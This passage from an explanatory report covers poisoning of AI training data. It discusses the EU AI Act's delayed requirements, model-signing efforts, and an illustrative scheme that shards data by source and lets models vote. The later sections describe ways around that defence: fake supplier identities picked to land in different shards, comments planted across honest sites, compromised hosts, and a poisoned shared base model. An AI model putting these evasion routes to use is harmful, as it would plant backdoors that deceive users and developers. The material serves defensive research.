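The agencies admit that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering. They call filtering a best-effort task and ask developers to publish evidence that their filters work. They also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. Few organisations could check a web corpus properly, and if they used someone else's pretrained model instead, the model's maker would face the same problem.

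Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that poison training data or pretrained components. The requirement applies "where appropriate" and does not name any method, so a developer could not tell from the article whether hashing the data would be enough.

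The duty has not started yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed it. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices

The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

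Article 15 also does not cover a general chatbot unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not mention poisoned training data. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists this provision as in force since 2 August 2025.

### What developers and hosts do

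Signing has advanced further for finished models than for training data. In June 2025, the OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source software security, announced a common format for signing models. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue in this format, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. The security company HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle, Google's platform for hosting models and datasets, is also adopting it.

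These signatures protect a model as it passes from one developer to the next, but a model that learned a backdoor from its training data would still have a valid signature.

OpenSSF plans to extend the format to dataset signatures and to add a list of training-data sources to the signed file, but has not yet done so. At an OpenSSF event in June 2025, speakers proposed putting models and datasets in one signed record. A developer who learned that a dataset was poisoned could then search for every model trained on it, which nobody could do for LAION-5B.

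NVIDIA's security documentation on developing software for businesses already describes model signing as covering datasets as well as code and documentation. But such a signature covers only the smaller datasets released with the model, unless the publisher also releases the training corpus.

After Carlini and colleagues' warnings, the maintainers of six image datasets published hashes, which is still the clearest documented change for datasets. Dolma 3's developer has also publicly documented its whole text pipeline. This helps outsiders look for weaknesses, as Graf and colleagues did, but attackers can study the same filters.

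### Combining source identity with voting

Reese and colleagues recommend using several safeguards together because none is sufficient alone. Two defences that each stop 90% of known attacks will not necessarily stop 99% together, since the same poison may get past both. A combination is more useful if one defence works in cases where the other fails.

Signatures and voting have this relationship. A signature shows who supplied the data but gives no protection if that supplier is dishonest. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) can tolerate poison, but it counts every poisoned document separately. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, changes DPA so that it counts corrupted sources instead:

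1. The developer verifies the source of each document, for example by checking a signature.
2. Software assigns the document to a shard using only the source's identity, so that everything from one source goes to the same shard.
3. The developer cleans each shard and trains a base model on it without using data from any other shard.
4. The models vote.

With k shards, the assignment rule is

shard = H(identity of the source) mod k

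An attacker who controls m sources can reach at most m shards. By the same argument as for DPA, the winner is safe if

n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2m + 1

Suppose 25 models vote 18 to 5, with two votes for other answers. The lead of 13 equals 2 × 6 + 1, so the answer is safe against six corrupted sources. If an attacker controls one source and plants 250 documents there, all 250 go to the same shard. At worst, one model switches its vote and the result becomes 17 to 6. This limit holds however many documents the attacker adds, alters or deletes in that source.

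If the software assigned documents individually, the 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly reach all 25 shards, and the proof would not apply. Each shard would get only about ten, which might be too few to plant a backdoor. Assigning by source loses this dilution and lets the attacker fully poison one model, but it guarantees that the other 24 are unaffected.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a source. The table applies the same vote to different attacks.

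| Attack | Corrupted sources | Models the attack could reach | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents from one supplier | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 documents from six suppliers | 6 | Up to 6 | Yes |
| Seven fake suppliers | 7 | Up to 7 | No |
| One planted comment on each of 250 honest sites | 250 | Almost certainly all 25 | No |
| Poison in a pretrained model that all 25 start from | None counted | All 25 | No |

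The easiest way around the defence is to create fake identities. If any domain name counts as a source, an attacker can register seven and choose names that the hash assigns to seven different shards. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop the attacker from choosing shards, but this would help little, because eight domains placed at random would still reach about seven of the 25 shards on average. As with the consensus rule, the developer has to make identities hard to obtain, for instance by accepting only suppliers with a signed contract, although that would exclude many honest newcomers.

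Compromised sites are harder to deal with because their owners may be honest and verified. Graf and colleagues' planted comments are an example. If 250 comments on different sites survive filtering, the developer has 250 corrupted sources, even if every site owner is honest. Removing comments would help, as would treating each commenter as a separate source, although an attacker can open many accounts. Someone who broke into a hosting company or a popular website plug-in could corrupt thousands of sites at once. The developer would have to count all the sites that depend on that company or plug-in as one source.

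An attacker can also gain extra votes when an honest site republishes a poisoned article, because the article then enters that site's shard too. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus to prevent this would break the third step of the procedure, because an attacker could copy an honest page and cause the software to delete the original. That deletion would change a shard that contains none of the attacker's documents.

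Anything that all the models share needs separate protection. This includes the pretrained model they start from, a model that writes synthetic data for every shard, and a model that paraphrases all the documents. Filters and random noise do not need this protection if the developer applies them within each shard, without learning anything from the other shards.

Large or specialised sources create further difficulties. If one encyclopedia supplies a tenth of the corpus, its shard will be much larger than average. The developer could divide the encyclopedia among three shards, but anyone who corrupted it could then change three votes. If only one supplier provides medical texts, only one of the 25 models will be trained on them, and the others may outvote it on medical questions.

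The method is therefore a poor fit for pretraining on the open web, and pretraining 25 models would also be expensive. It is better suited to fine-tuning, where a developer may have a dozen or so suppliers under contract. Suppose 15 companies each provide training examples, and the 15 resulting models vote 11 to 3, with one vote for another answer. The lead of 8 guarantees that three companies could not have changed the winning answer, even by poisoning everything they delivered, provided that the shared pretrained model is clean. The guarantee would not hold if five of the companies had hired the same dishonest subcontractor.

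For web pretraining, a developer could instead train one model and limit how many documents it accepts from each source. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need at least 25 sources to plant 250 documents. The limit doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour, and fake identities defeat it in the same way. The limit would also discard most of the pages from large honest sites. The developer could exempt sites with good moderation, but attackers would then have more reason to target them.
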